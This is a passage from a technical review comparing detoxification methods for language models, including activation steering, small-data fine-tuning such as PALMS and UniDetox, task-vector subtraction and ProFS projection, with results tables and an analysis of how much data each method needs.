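Other experiments give mixed support for this reasoning. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) compares fitting the layers separately with fitting them in order. For a version of Activation Transport that learns only shifts, fitting in order lowered the share of toxic continuations from 1.12% to 0.68% on Gemma2-2B and from 1.78% to 1.21% on Llama3-8B. For Lin-AcT it made little difference. The shift-only version also beat Lin-AcT when both fitted the layers in order, so learning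 scales as well as shifts does not always help.

### How LinEAS compares with other methods

Maiorca tests LinEAS on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and on 2,546 harder ones from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET). All the trained methods had the same 64 sentences. Four of the competitors need a short explanation:

- **Prompting** puts the instruction "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" before each prompt.
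- **CAA** adds a mean-difference vector at every layer.
- **ReFT** trains a small projection that can combine different numbers within an activation.
- **LoFIT-RL** uses reinforcement learning, with the test's own toxicity classifier as the reward. This gives it a large advantage, so it serves as a guide to what is possible.

The toxicity columns give the percentage of continuations that the classifier flagged. Perplexity is for the steered model on Wikipedia text, and MMLU is in percent.

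| Model | Method | Toxic, RTP | Toxic, TET | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsteered | 3.00 | 23.09 | 13.67 | 60.95 |
| | Prompting | 4.07 | 21.02 | 13.65 | 60.96 |
| | CAA | 1.15 | 5.77 | 19.30 | 37.67 |
| | ReFT | 2.57 | 18.17 | 15.58 | 58.84 |
| | ITI | 1.87 | 18.16 | 12.39 | 60.88 |
| | Lin-AcT | 1.50 | 13.88 | 13.88 | 60.09 |
| | LinEAS | 1.07 | 12.70 | 14.10 | 59.97 |
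| | LoFIT-RL | 0.37 | 4.36 | 14.12 | 59.74 |
| Gemma2-2B | Unsteered | 4.00 | 13.39 | 14.79 | 53.03 |
| | Prompting | 4.60 | 12.32 | 14.81 | 53.18 |
| | CAA | 0.80 | 2.44 | 23.52 | 26.86 |
| | ReFT | 2.85 | 11.15 | 19.93 | 48.99 |
| | ITI | 1.17 | 7.15 | 14.00 | 52.78 |
| | Lin-AcT | 1.60 | 7.76 | 14.78 | 52.43 |
| | LinEAS | 0.73 | 4.02 | 15.46 | 52.22 |
| | LoFIT-RL | 0.40 | 1.76 | 15.43 | 52.17 |
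| Qwen2.5-7B | Unsteered | 3.92 | 25.16 | 10.67 | 74.26 |
| | Prompting | 6.80 | 21.22 | 10.65 | 74.23 |
| | CAA | 1.20 | 9.25 | 12.83 | 48.58 |
| | ReFT | 3.33 | 20.38 | 13.80 | 70.43 |
| | ITI | 2.63 | 19.98 | 9.63 | 74.08 |
| | Lin-AcT | 2.72 | 21.64 | 11.42 | 72.18 |
| | LinEAS | 1.95 | 14.95 | 10.91 | 73.67 |
| | LoFIT-RL | 1.10 | 7.11 | 10.91 | 73.87 |

Excluding LoFIT-RL, LinEAS removed the most toxicity of the methods that kept the model's other abilities nearly intact. It cut the share of toxic continuations on RTP by a factor of 5.5 for Gemma2-2B, but only by half for Qwen2.5-7B. MMLU scores fell by less than one point for each model.

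LinEAS's lead over Lin-AcT and ITI is less certain than it looks in the table. On RTP, half a percentage point is only five continuations, and the TET results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are also close. For Qwen2.5-7B, LinEAS leads Lin-AcT on TET by almost seven points. But in an earlier version of the experiment, Rodríguez and colleagues reported 15.4% for LinEAS and 16.0% for Lin-AcT, so most of that lead comes from Lin-AcT's worse score in the newer version. The earlier version also included DeepSeek-7B, which is not in the newer table, and Lin-AcT did slightly better than LinEAS on that model. The evidence for LinEAS is clearest on Gemma2-2B, where its TET score was well below those of ITI and Lin-AcT in both versions.

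A steering vector can easily ruin a model. On Gemma2-2B, CAA left little toxicity, but MMLU fell almost to the level of guessing. Adding a full-strength vector at every layer is a more likely cause than using unpaired data. When Rodríguez and colleagues steered only the middle layer, both the damage and the reduction in toxicity nearly disappeared. Maiorca points out that CAA's designers intended it for paired data, but this is unlikely to be the main cause, since changing the pairing leaves a mean-difference vector unchanged. CAA can work in a different setup. Nguyen and colleagues got much better results with it on the same model, with 1.20% toxic continuations and an MMLU score of 51.7%.

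Prompting made RTP continuations more toxic for all three models, possibly because a model without instruction training treats the request as text to continue, and the request itself mentions toxicity.

Training on Qwen2.5-7B took 30 seconds for Lin-AcT, 37 for ITI and 500 for LinEAS on one graphics processor. LoFIT-RL needed 27,300 seconds, or about seven and a half hours. In a user study that included the unsteered model as a fourth option, people preferred LinEAS's continuations 57.7% of the time, Lin-AcT's 18.4% and ITI's 11.7%.

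LinEAS can also learn to leave most numbers alone. An optional penalty grows with the distance of each scale from 1 and of each shift from 0:

penalty = γ · Σ (|ω − 1| + |b|) + a similar term for whole layers

A larger γ leaves more numbers unadjusted. On Qwen2.5-7B, adjusting about 1% of the numbers reduced toxicity about as much as adjusting all of them, and both perplexity and MMLU improved slightly. Training for only 100 steps left much of the toxicity in place, while training for 10,000 gradually damaged the model's other abilities.

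### Separate vectors for insults, threats and hatred

A threat and a swear word have little in common apart from being toxic, so one direction may not fit both. Cho and colleagues trained one probe vector for each of four categories in Jigsaw's data (insults, identity-based hatred, obscenity and threats) and a fifth for toxic comments that fit none of these. Their work is a useful test of whether one direction is enough, although it used about 160,000 labelled comments and so is not a small-data method.

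At each token, the program averages the activations of the text so far and compares the result with the five vectors. It then subtracts a multiple of the most similar vector from the last activation, unless every cosine similarity is negative. On the 1,199 challenging prompts, unsteered GPT-2 Large had an average toxicity of 0.415. Steering with a single probe vector reduced this to 0.224, and the full method reduced it to 0.089.

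Part of that gain came from adjusting the strength at every token. The results by category leave this out:

| Category | Training comments | Unsteered | Single vector | Category vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity | 8,449 | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 7,877 | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Identity hatred | 1,405 | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |
| Threat | 478 | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |

Cho and colleagues argue that the single vector mostly represents the common categories. This fits the large improvement for identity hatred and threats, but insults improved almost as much despite being common.

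Another test weakens the case for named categories. Without the fifth vector, toxicity was 0.274, worse than with the single vector. The four categories evidently miss much of what makes text toxic, though the program may also have skipped steering more often because it had fewer vectors to match.

Steering hardly changed perplexity, which was 18.78 compared with 18.77 for the unsteered model. But Cho and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia text, where there is little to steer, so the result mainly shows that the method has little effect on such text. A human evaluation on 100 prompts is better evidence of fluency, as raters judged the steered continuations to be as natural as the unsteered ones.

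Subtracting the identity-hatred vector also makes some neutral names for groups, such as "lesbians", less likely, even in sentences that aren't hateful. This happens because those names are among the tokens most similar to the vector.

### Directions that depend on the text

Cluster-aware steering groups similar texts without category labels. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called CHaRS, which clusters the toxic and non-toxic activations separately, then matches toxic clusters to nearby non-toxic ones.

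Suppose that toxic activations form clusters centred on (4, 0) and (0, 4), and non-toxic ones form clusters centred on (1, 0) and (0, 1). The overall mean difference is (−1.5, −1.5). Adding this to (4, 0) gives (2.5, −1.5), which is far from both non-toxic clusters. If the program instead matches each toxic cluster with its nearest non-toxic one, it gets two vectors, (−3, 0) and (0, −3). The first moves (4, 0) to (1, 0).

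A new activation x rarely lies exactly at a centre, so CHaRS blends the vectors:

steered x = x + α · Σ wᵢⱼ(x) · (bⱼ − aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the centre of a toxic cluster and bⱼ is the centre of a non-toxic one. The weight wᵢⱼ(x) is larger when x is close to aᵢ and when the two clusters match well, and the weights add up to 1. An activation at (2, 2) is equally far from both toxic centres, so it would get half of each vector. These halves add up to (−1.5, −1.5), the same as the overall mean difference.

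Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Lin-AcT, fitting the layers in order, on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts:

| Model | Method | Toxic continuations (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Unsteered | 2.93 | 14.40 | 53.0 |
| | Lin-AcT | 0.67 | 14.62 | 51.8 |
| | CHaRS | 0.53 | 15.06 | 50.7 |
| Llama3-8B | Unsteered | 4.80 | 9.17 | 65.5 |
| | Lin-AcT | 1.93 | 9.32 | 64.6 |
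| | CHaRS | 1.23 | 9.85 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unsteered | 3.43 | 10.13 | 74.3 |
| | Lin-AcT | 1.80 | 10.36 | 73.7 |
| | CHaRS | 1.03 | 10.61 | 73.4 |

CHaRS left fewer toxic continuations on all three models, but with higher perplexity and a lower MMLU score each time. As with influence weighting, stronger steering may partly explain this. On Gemma2-2B, the reduction is only one or two toxic continuations in a thousand. Clustering also needs more examples than a single average does, because dividing 32 sentences among five clusters would leave about six in each.

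### Correcting what earlier layers missed

Nguyen and colleagues also keep one vector per layer but compute it differently, using an idea from the controllers that regulate machines. If a heater's power depends only on the current gap between the actual and desired temperature, the room settles slightly too cold, because the power falls as the gap closes until it only replaces the heat that escapes. Nguyen and colleagues argue that mean-difference steering has the same weakness, because each layer can reintroduce some of the toxic difference that earlier corrections removed.

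Their method, PID steering, adds two terms to the usual vector. Let r(k) be the difference between the non-toxic and toxic averages that remains at layer k after steering the layers before it. The new vector is

u(k) = K_p · r(k) + K_i · [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + K_d · [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

The first term is proportional to the remaining difference. The second adds up the differences from earlier layers, so a small error that persists gets a growing correction. The third responds to changes between layers and reduces overshooting. Suppose the difference in one number is 4, 3 and 2.5 at three successive layers. With K_p = 1, K_i = 0.1 and K_d = 0.05, the third layer's correction is 2.5 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 3.175, compared with 2.5 from the first term alone.

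The method uses the feedback only while computing the vectors from example texts. Each layer's vector stays fixed when the model generates text, so unlike CHaRS, the method does not adapt to different kinds of toxicity.

On Gemma2-2B, 0.51% of continuations were toxic with PID steering, compared with 0.68% for the same shift-only method without the extra terms. Perplexity rose from 14.9 to 15.2 and MMLU fell from 51.8% to 51.3%, so the drop in toxicity may again come from stronger steering. The result on Llama3-8B is more promising because toxic continuations fell from 1.21% to 0.72% while perplexity improved from 9.8 to 9.6 and MMLU from 64.2% to 64.5%. But the toxicity scores varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points between runs, which is about as large as the gain.

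The CHaRS and PID experiments did not include LinEAS, and scores from separate studies cannot show which method is best. On Gemma2-2B, the lowest reported shares of toxic RTP continuations were 0.73% for LinEAS, 0.53% for CHaRS and 0.51% for PID steering. But the score for Lin-AcT also varied across the three studies (1.60%, 0.67% and 1.00%, respectively), even though all three used 1,000 prompts from the same dataset and a RoBERTa toxicity classifier. Differences in setup evidently affect the results more than the choice among these three methods does.

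## Can a few hundred texts change the model itself, and work on other models?

A steering vector works only while a program adds it to the model's activations. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so nothing extra has to run afterwards. Training GPT-2 on 150,000 clean documents made it only modestly less toxic, but far fewer texts can do more if researchers write or select them for the purpose.

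### Eighty written answers for GPT-3

In an early demonstration from OpenAI, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 questions, each with an answer of 40 to 340 words. They chose eight sensitive topics, such as health and terrorism, and wrote down the position the model should take on each. Ten questions addressed topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, for example "What makes a person beautiful?" The other 70 covered general subjects such as housing in San Francisco. A professional writer wrote the answers after a first set, written by one of the researchers, had produced poor output.

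Training went through the 80 examples twice in batches of four, so the weights were updated only 40 times. Solaiman and Dennison then asked the models 40 new questions, 34 of which had no close match in the training set. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted the intended position. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the average over the eight topics rose from 2.9 to 3.9. The gain was 1.8 points for questions about human characteristics and behaviour but only 0.2 for terrorism. Toxicity scores from Perspective fell, most clearly for the largest model.

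The model kept nearly all its other abilities. On 18 tests, mostly of arithmetic and language, 11 scores stayed within one percentage point of the original, and the largest drop was 2.1 points.

As a control, Solaiman and Dennison trained other copies of GPT-3 on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia. These copies were less toxic than the original but more toxic than the copies trained on the 80 answers, so well-written text seems to help a little whatever it is about. The extracts were not in the question-and-answer form that the test used, so some of the advantage of the 80 answers could come from their format.

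The choice of 80 examples is also limited evidence of how many are needed to reduce toxicity. In preliminary experiments, results levelled off at around 60 examples, but those results measured punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question.

Small training sets need careful checking. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations, which became more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect code or health information. In a set of 80 answers, 5% would be four bad answers.

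### Subtracting the effect of toxic text

The PALMS dataset contained only good examples. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, trained a model on toxic text and then reversed the change. Let θ be the list of the base model's weights and θ_tox the same list after fine-tuning on toxic comments. The difference is called a task vector:

τ = θ_tox − θ

The detoxified model has the weights

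θ − λτ

where λ sets how far to go. If toxic training raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.54, then with λ = 0.5 the detoxified model has 0.48.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on comments from Civil Comments with a toxicity above 0.8, then subtracted the resulting change in weights, called the task vector, from the original model. This reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead reduced the share to 1.8% and raised perplexity to 17.2. A random change of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change matters.

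Subtraction works only between models with the same architecture, because each number in τ corresponds to a particular weight. Each architecture therefore needs its own toxic copy. The method has also worked poorly on some newer models. When Lu and colleagues tried it on LLaMA2-7B, with a limit on how much perplexity could rise, TP stayed at 0.58.

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports a similar failure on the same model. Its explanation is that part of τ is common to fine-tuning on many different tasks, so subtracting τ damages other abilities before it removes much toxicity. The paper estimates this common part from seven unrelated fine-tuned models and removes it from τ first. This reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the control tasks.

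### Turning the change into text

UniDetox, the method of Lu and colleagues, expresses the reversed change as text. Any language model can train on text, whatever its size or vocabulary. The method has three steps:

1. **Make a toxic copy.** Fine-tune a copy of GPT-2 XL on 25,150 hateful statements about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion.
2. **Sample text that the copy would be unlikely to write.** At each step, choose the next token with a probability proportional to p(token) / p_tox(token), where p comes from the original model and p_tox from the copy. Exclude every token whose probability in the original is less than a tenth of the most likely token's.
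3. **Fine-tune the target model.** Train it on 640 such texts of up to 256 tokens each.

Suppose the text so far is "My new neighbour is". The original gives "rude" a probability of 0.50, "friendly" 0.30 and "zinc" 0.04, and the copy gives them 0.60, 0.10 and 0.01. The ratios of the original's probabilities to the copy's are 0.83, 3 and 4, so "zinc" would be the most likely choice without the exclusion rule. The rule drops "zinc" because 0.04 is less than a tenth of 0.50, which leaves "rude" with a probability of 0.22 and "friendly" with 0.78.

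The finished texts look like ordinary web pages. The published samples include a climate blog, an advertisement for motorcycle tours, and a sports story that starts with baseball but later describes its subject as a soccer coach. The texts' average toxicity score was 0.003, compared with 0.008 for text that GPT-2 XL writes without the toxic copy. They don't discuss insults or prejudice, so it is not obvious why they would make a model less toxic.

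### Why ordinary-looking text can help

The explanation depends on how each text would change the weights. Let g(x) be the gradient of log p(x), which gives, for every weight, how fast the log-probability of text x rises as that weight increases. If toxic training changes the weights only slightly, then

log p_tox(x) ≈ log p(x) + τ · g(x)

The sampling score of a text is the logarithm of the ratio in step 2:

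s(x) = log p(x) − log p_tox(x) ≈ −τ · g(x)

One small step of fine-tuning on x adds a multiple of g(x) to the weights. A text with a high score therefore moves the weights roughly in the direction of −τ, the direction task arithmetic uses. The paper's main text gives the correct sign, but its appendix omits the minus sign from the last formula. As written, that formula would mean that the selected texts make the model more toxic.

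For example, suppose a model has two weights and τ = (2, −1). A text with the gradient (−1, 1) scores −(−2 − 1) = 3, while one with the gradient (1, 1) scores −(2 − 1) = −1. Training on the first text with a step size of 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.1, 0.1), which undoes a little of the toxic change in each weight.

The derivation assumes a small toxic change and a single update, but Lu and colleagues made three passes over the hateful statements and thousands of updates on the sampled texts. The score also leaves out any part of the gradient at right angles to τ, so a text can score well and still teach the model a news style or false facts. The most important limit is that the argument applies only to GPT-2 XL, because other models have different weights and therefore different gradients. Experiments are needed to find out whether the texts work on those models.

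### Results on three larger models

Lu and colleagues chose the number of training steps using GPT-2 XL, then used the same texts and settings for three larger models. They tried two learning rates, which set the size of each update: 0.00005 with 3,000 steps and 0.00001 with 5,000. The prompts came from ToxiGen. The toxic copy's training texts included no statements about people with disabilities.

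| Model | Training | TP, groups in the toxic data | TP, people with disabilities | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | none | 0.78 | 0.82 | 34.4 |
| | higher rate | 0.28 | 0.17 | 30.2 |
| | lower rate | 0.55 | 0.56 | 34.1 |
| Falcon-7B | none | 0.60 | 0.53 | 39.3 |
| | higher rate | 0.33 | 0.27 | 34.0 |
| | lower rate | 0.42 | 0.39 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 0.58 | 0.49 | 41.7 |
| | higher rate | 0.29 | 0.26 | 36.3 |
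| | lower rate | 0.55 | 0.45 | 37.3 |

At the higher rate, the texts clearly worked on models that had not been used to produce them. TP fell by 45% to 64% for the groups in the toxic data, and by about as much or more for people with disabilities, who were not in that data. The method evidently does more than suppress statements about particular groups, although all the prompts came from the same dataset.

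The loss of knowledge was substantial. LLaMA2-7B's drop from 41.7% to 36.3% removed about a third of its advantage over guessing. The lower rate did not reliably prevent this. With it, LLaMA2-7B still lost 4.4 points, while TP fell by only 0.03. The steered models also repeated themselves more.

Text selected by probability differences has transferred traits between models in other work too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues that picks pairs of answers for which a hidden instruction makes a teacher model favour the preferred answer more strongly. Training on these pairs strengthened the trait in the instruction, even in student models unrelated to the teacher. This makes UniDetox's transfer more believable, though the traits and the training were different.

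Ordinary-looking text may still not be the best choice. In *Detoxification for LLM*, fine-tuning the same four models on cleaned-up versions of hateful statements reduced toxicity more than UniDetox did. Training on text about the same subject as the test prompts probably helps.

### How small the dataset is

The 640 texts contain at most 163,840 tokens. At eight texts per step, 3,000 steps use 24,000 texts, so the model processes each one 37.5 times on average. At the lower rate, it processes each one 62.5 times. Only the final stage uses so little data, since making the toxic copy takes 25,150 labelled statements.

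That first stage is needed only once, which saves time when there are several models to detoxify. With UniDetox, Lu and colleagues needed about 4.4 hours on one graphics processor for all four models, including the search for good settings. Training a separate toxic copy of each model, as DExperts and task arithmetic require, took 23.5 hours. LM-Steer was faster than UniDetox, at 2.7 hours.

### Plain GPT-2 text also reduces toxicity

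As a control, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on text that GPT-2 XL had written normally, without any contrast with the toxic copy. This also reduced toxicity in three of the four models. The table gives TP for the groups in the toxic data, with Perspective as the classifier:

| Model | No training | Plain GPT-2 text | UniDetox, lower rate | UniDetox, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
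| OPT-6.7B | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Training on the plain text used the lower learning rate, so the third column of figures is the fair comparison. The plain text achieved about two thirds of UniDetox's reduction on OPT-6.7B, a little under half on GPT-2 XL and Falcon-7B, and none on LLaMA2-7B. With Detoxify as the classifier, the plain text came closer to UniDetox on Falcon-7B, lowering TP from 0.60 to 0.46, while UniDetox lowered it to 0.42.

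Unprompted GPT-2 text is mostly clean, so training on it is rather like training on non-toxic documents. The contrast with the toxic copy reduces toxicity further, but part of that difference may come from longer training, since Lu and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps on the plain text and 5,000 on the UniDetox text.

The UniDetox paper does not report results for plain text at the higher rate, where UniDetox had its largest effect. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop from 0.58 to 0.29 on LLaMA2-7B comes from the selection of the texts and how much from training on any clean prose at that rate.

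Training on the control, plain GPT-2 text, lowered LLaMA2-7B's MMLU score by 4.0 points and Falcon-7B's by 4.8, nearly as much as UniDetox did at the same rate. The main cause of the lost knowledge therefore seems to be training a stronger model to imitate a weaker one.

The printed samples suggest that the detoxified models closely imitate their training texts. After a prompt about bisexuality, GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B produced word for word the same sentence about a new study released on Wednesday. One other continuation, about a study in a health journal, also appears in both models' lists. Unless someone copied the samples into the wrong list, both models learned these stock phrases from the 640 texts.

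### Removing toxic directions from the weights

A few hundred pairs can also change the weights without fine-tuning. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProFS (projection filter for subspaces). This method finds the directions in which toxic and non-toxic activations differ and stops part of the model from adding to the activations in those directions.

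Their pairs consist of a passage from Wikipedia and a toxic variant generated by a language model. For each of the later layers, ProFS does the following:

1. **Subtract.** Compute the activation of each text and subtract the non-toxic activation from the toxic one in every pair. Stack the n differences as the rows of a matrix T₀.
2. **Centre.** Let μ be the average non-toxic activation. Remove the part of each difference that lies along μ: T = T₀(I − μμᵀ / ‖μ‖²).
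3. **Find the main directions.** Apply singular value decomposition to T. It gives a direction v₁ of length 1 along which the differences are largest overall, then the next largest direction v₂ at right angles to it, and so on.
4. **Project.** Keep the first k directions, compute P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ, and replace the weight matrix W with (I − P)W.

The matrix W produces the output of the layer's feed-forward part. Suppose this output is (5, 5) and there is one toxic direction, v = (0.6, 0.8). The output's component along v is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Subtracting 7v = (4.2, 5.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. An output that started with no such component would stay the same, whereas a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount. The new W permanently replaces the old one, so generation takes no longer than before.

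In GPT-2 Medium, the tokens closest to the first two directions were mostly obscenities. The next two corresponded to general topics such as politics, so Uppaal and colleagues removed only two directions per layer. They removed ten in larger models.

The centring step protects ordinary grammar, because μ corresponds to commas and common words such as "the". Without centring, toxicity fell further, but perplexity tripled and the output became nonsense. The choice of layers matters too. Editing the last ten of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers reduced toxicity from 48.0 to 26.8 on a scale up to 100, but editing the first ten raised it to 74.6.

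### Comparison with preference training

Companies often train chat models on pairs of better and worse answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by raising the probability of the better text c relative to the worse text t. For one pair the loss is

−log σ( β [ log(p_new(c) / p(c)) − log(p_new(t) / p(t)) ] )

Here p is the original model, p_new is the model in training, and β controls how strongly training responds to the pair. In a simplified one-layer model, Uppaal and colleagues show that the first DPO update contains the toxic directions ProFS is designed to find, mixed with noise and with the common-word direction μ. DPO has to average the noise away over many pairs, while ProFS uses singular value decomposition to extract the strongest directions directly. In GPT-2, the first DPO updates overlapped with the ProFS directions much more than a random matrix did.

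On the 1,199 challenging prompts, the two methods gave GPT-2 Medium the following results:

| Method | Pairs | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| DPO | 500 | 37.6 | 29.8 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 36.4 | 29.9 |
| ProFS | 500 | 26.8 | 32.5 |

With the same 500 pairs, ProFS removed about twice as much toxicity as DPO, with a small loss of fluency, and it still worked with far fewer pairs. It took 16 seconds, compared with 187 for DPO. DExperts reached a toxicity of 13.9 in a related test on the same model, but its output was less fluent than ProFS's. Preference training may be more competitive with more data or larger models. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) trained models on contrastive pairs the models had generated themselves, and toxicity kept falling as the number of prompts grew from 3,000 to 20,000.

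ProFS also tolerates wrong labels. Swapping the toxic and non-toxic halves of a pair turns its difference d into −d. The directions depend only on the sum of the products ddᵀ, and (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ, so the swap doesn't change them. With half the labels swapped, toxicity was 28.2 after ProFS, almost as low as with correct labels, and 51.4 after DPO, higher than in the original model.

This tolerance has a drawback, because ProFS removes whatever differs most within the pairs, toxic or not. Good pairing therefore matters more than it does for a mean-difference vector. Suppose the first number in an activation represents toxicity and the second represents the subject:

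| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Toxic, football | (1, 3) |
| Clean, football | (0, 3) |
| Toxic, cooking | (1, −3) |
| Clean, cooking | (0, −3) |

If each toxic text has the right partner, both differences are (1, 0) and the main direction is toxicity. If the partners are swapped, the differences are (1, 6) and (1, −6). Their average is still (1, 0), but the main direction is now (0, 1), which is the subject. If we ignore centring, ProFS would then remove the model's ability to tell football from cooking and keep the toxicity. The toxic variants in Uppaal's data often drift from the original subject, which may be why general topics appear among the leading directions.

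### Using ProFS on other models

The directions found in one model don't carry over to another, but the same text pairs can be used to find new ones. Uppaal and colleagues applied the same kind of data to four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. Each model's average accuracy on seven standard tests changed by less than one point.

Later work keeps the projection but looks for toxic directions that all layers share. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) reports lower toxicity than ProFS, using a shared subspace that usually has less than 1% of an activation's dimensions. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, removing random directions instead of the chosen ones had little effect on toxicity, which is good evidence that the choice matters. Projecting in early layers damaged the model's abilities, as it had with ProFS.

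Standard tests may miss some of the harm. Si, Li and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. Methods that change activations or weights, where they place ProFS, often made the models less useful for other tasks. About half of the 27 methods they surveyed, including ProFS, had no published tests on medium-sized or large models.

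## How much data is enough?

With a few dozen toxic and a few dozen non-toxic texts, a simple steering component can achieve most of the reduction in toxicity that it would with a thousand of each. Preference training keeps improving up to much larger dataset sizes. Most of the toxicity experiments compare only two dataset sizes, so they show roughly where the gains slow down but not the exact minimum needed.

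### From 650 comments to 160,000

In 2021 Liu and colleagues trained the expert and anti-expert of DExperts on datasets of 40,960, 204,800, 1.024 million, 5.12 million and 10.24 million tokens. The smallest contained about 650 toxic comments, and the largest was about the size of their full toxic collection. They then used these models to steer GPT-2 Large on 1,000 prompts.

After three minutes of training on 650 comments, DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi, the strongest earlier method tested. GeDi steers with a small model that estimates how likely each next token is to belong to a toxic text. Its EMT was 0.363, compared with 0.527 for the unsteered model and 0.314 for DExperts trained on all the comments. Less than 0.4% of the toxic comments gave about three quarters of the reduction achieved with all of them. Toxicity kept falling as the datasets grew, but the last quarter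 of the reduction required 250 times as much data.

The figure of 650 leaves out the non-toxic comments used to train the expert, and there were probably about as many of those. Both small models also started from GPT-2, which could already write English, so training on the comments only had to change what it tended to write.

### From 32 sentences to 1,024

Rodríguez and colleagues trained LinEAS and competing methods on 32 sentences of each kind, then again on 1,024. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations on the harder TET prompts, averaged over Gemma2-2B, DeepSeek-7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Without steering, the average was 20.1%.

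| Method | 32 of each kind | 1,024 of each kind | Share of the larger set's reduction achieved with 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | 15.3 | 11.8 | 58% |
| Lin-AcT | 12.2 | 10.2 | 80% |
| LinEAS | 11.1 | 9.9 | 88% |
| ReFT | 15.0 | 17.2 | more data made it worse |

LinEAS gained little from 32 times as much data. Even that gain is hard to attribute to the extra data, because training on the larger set also ran for ten times as many steps. ITI gained the most, with its share of toxic continuations on Gemma2-2B falling from 7.2% to 2.7%, below the 3.5% for LinEAS.

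LinEAS therefore has an advantage mainly with small datasets. With 1,024 sentences, on every model, either ITI or Lin-AcT did slightly better than LinEAS. Rodríguez and colleagues describe LinEAS as well ahead of all other methods on these prompts, but their own figures contradict this.

More data also made CAA much less destructive. With 1,024 sentences instead of 32, Gemma2-2B's MMLU score after steering rose from 26.9% to 46.4% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 48.6% to 68.6%, while most of the reduction in toxicity remained. So part of the damage came from noise in vectors based on too few sentences, not just from steering every layer at full strength. DeepSeek-7B was an exception, since CAA wrecked its output with either dataset.

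### Pairs, gates and preference training

In a small test on GPT-2 Large, Li and colleagues found no benefit from using 40 pairs for DeStein instead of 20.

For preference training, the method mattered more than the amount of data. Increasing DPO's training data from 500 pairs to 2,000 lowered toxicity by only about one point, and ProFS did far better with 500. But preference training can keep improving slowly as data is added, as it did with up to 20,000 prompts in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*.

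Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, tested a wider range of sizes for a different component, a gate that sets how strongly to steer each token. The gate is a simple classifier at each layer. They trained it on 4 to 512 sentences, repeated each size 100 times with new random draws, and tested it on 512 other sentences. Accuracy rose with the number of sentences and then levelled off. Accuracy also varied less between draws as the number of sentences grew, so a larger set reduces the risk of an unlucky selection.

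This experiment measured how well the gate recognises toxic text. It did not measure the toxicity of the steered output, so it can't show how many sentences the complete method needs. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used 32 toxic, 32 non-toxic and 32 control sentences in their main experiments.

### Why the gains level off

The pattern is what one would expect from averaging. Suppose that pair i gives an activation difference

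dᵢ = s + eᵢ

where s is the difference that all pairs share and eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to this pair, such as its subject. The steering vector is the average of the n differences, which equals s plus the average of the noise terms. If σ² is the average squared length of eᵢ and the pairs are independent, the squared length of the averaged noise is about σ²/n.

Activations contain thousands of numbers, so random noise is usually almost at right angles to s. By Pythagoras, the length of the steering vector is then about √(‖s‖² + σ²/n), and its cosine with the true direction is

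cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + r/n), where r = σ² / ‖s‖²

The ratio r compares the variation between pairs with the size of the shared difference. The table shows the cosine for two values of r. The last column gives √(r/n), the length of the noise per unit of movement in the intended direction, when r is 10.

| Pairs | Cosine, r = 10 | Cosine, r = 25 | Noise per unit of signal, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
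| 20 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| 250 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Going from 5 pairs to 32 changes the direction a great deal, while going from 250 to 1,000 barely changes it.

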